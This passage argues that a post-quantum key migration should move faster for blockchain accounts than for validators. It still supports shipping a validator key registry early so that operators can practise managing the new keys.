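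The case for speed is stronger for accounts than for validators, because account owners can switch a few at a time, while validators have to change together. The validators' key registry is still worth shipping early because, as *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* suggests, it would let operators practice managing the new keys before any vote depends on them.
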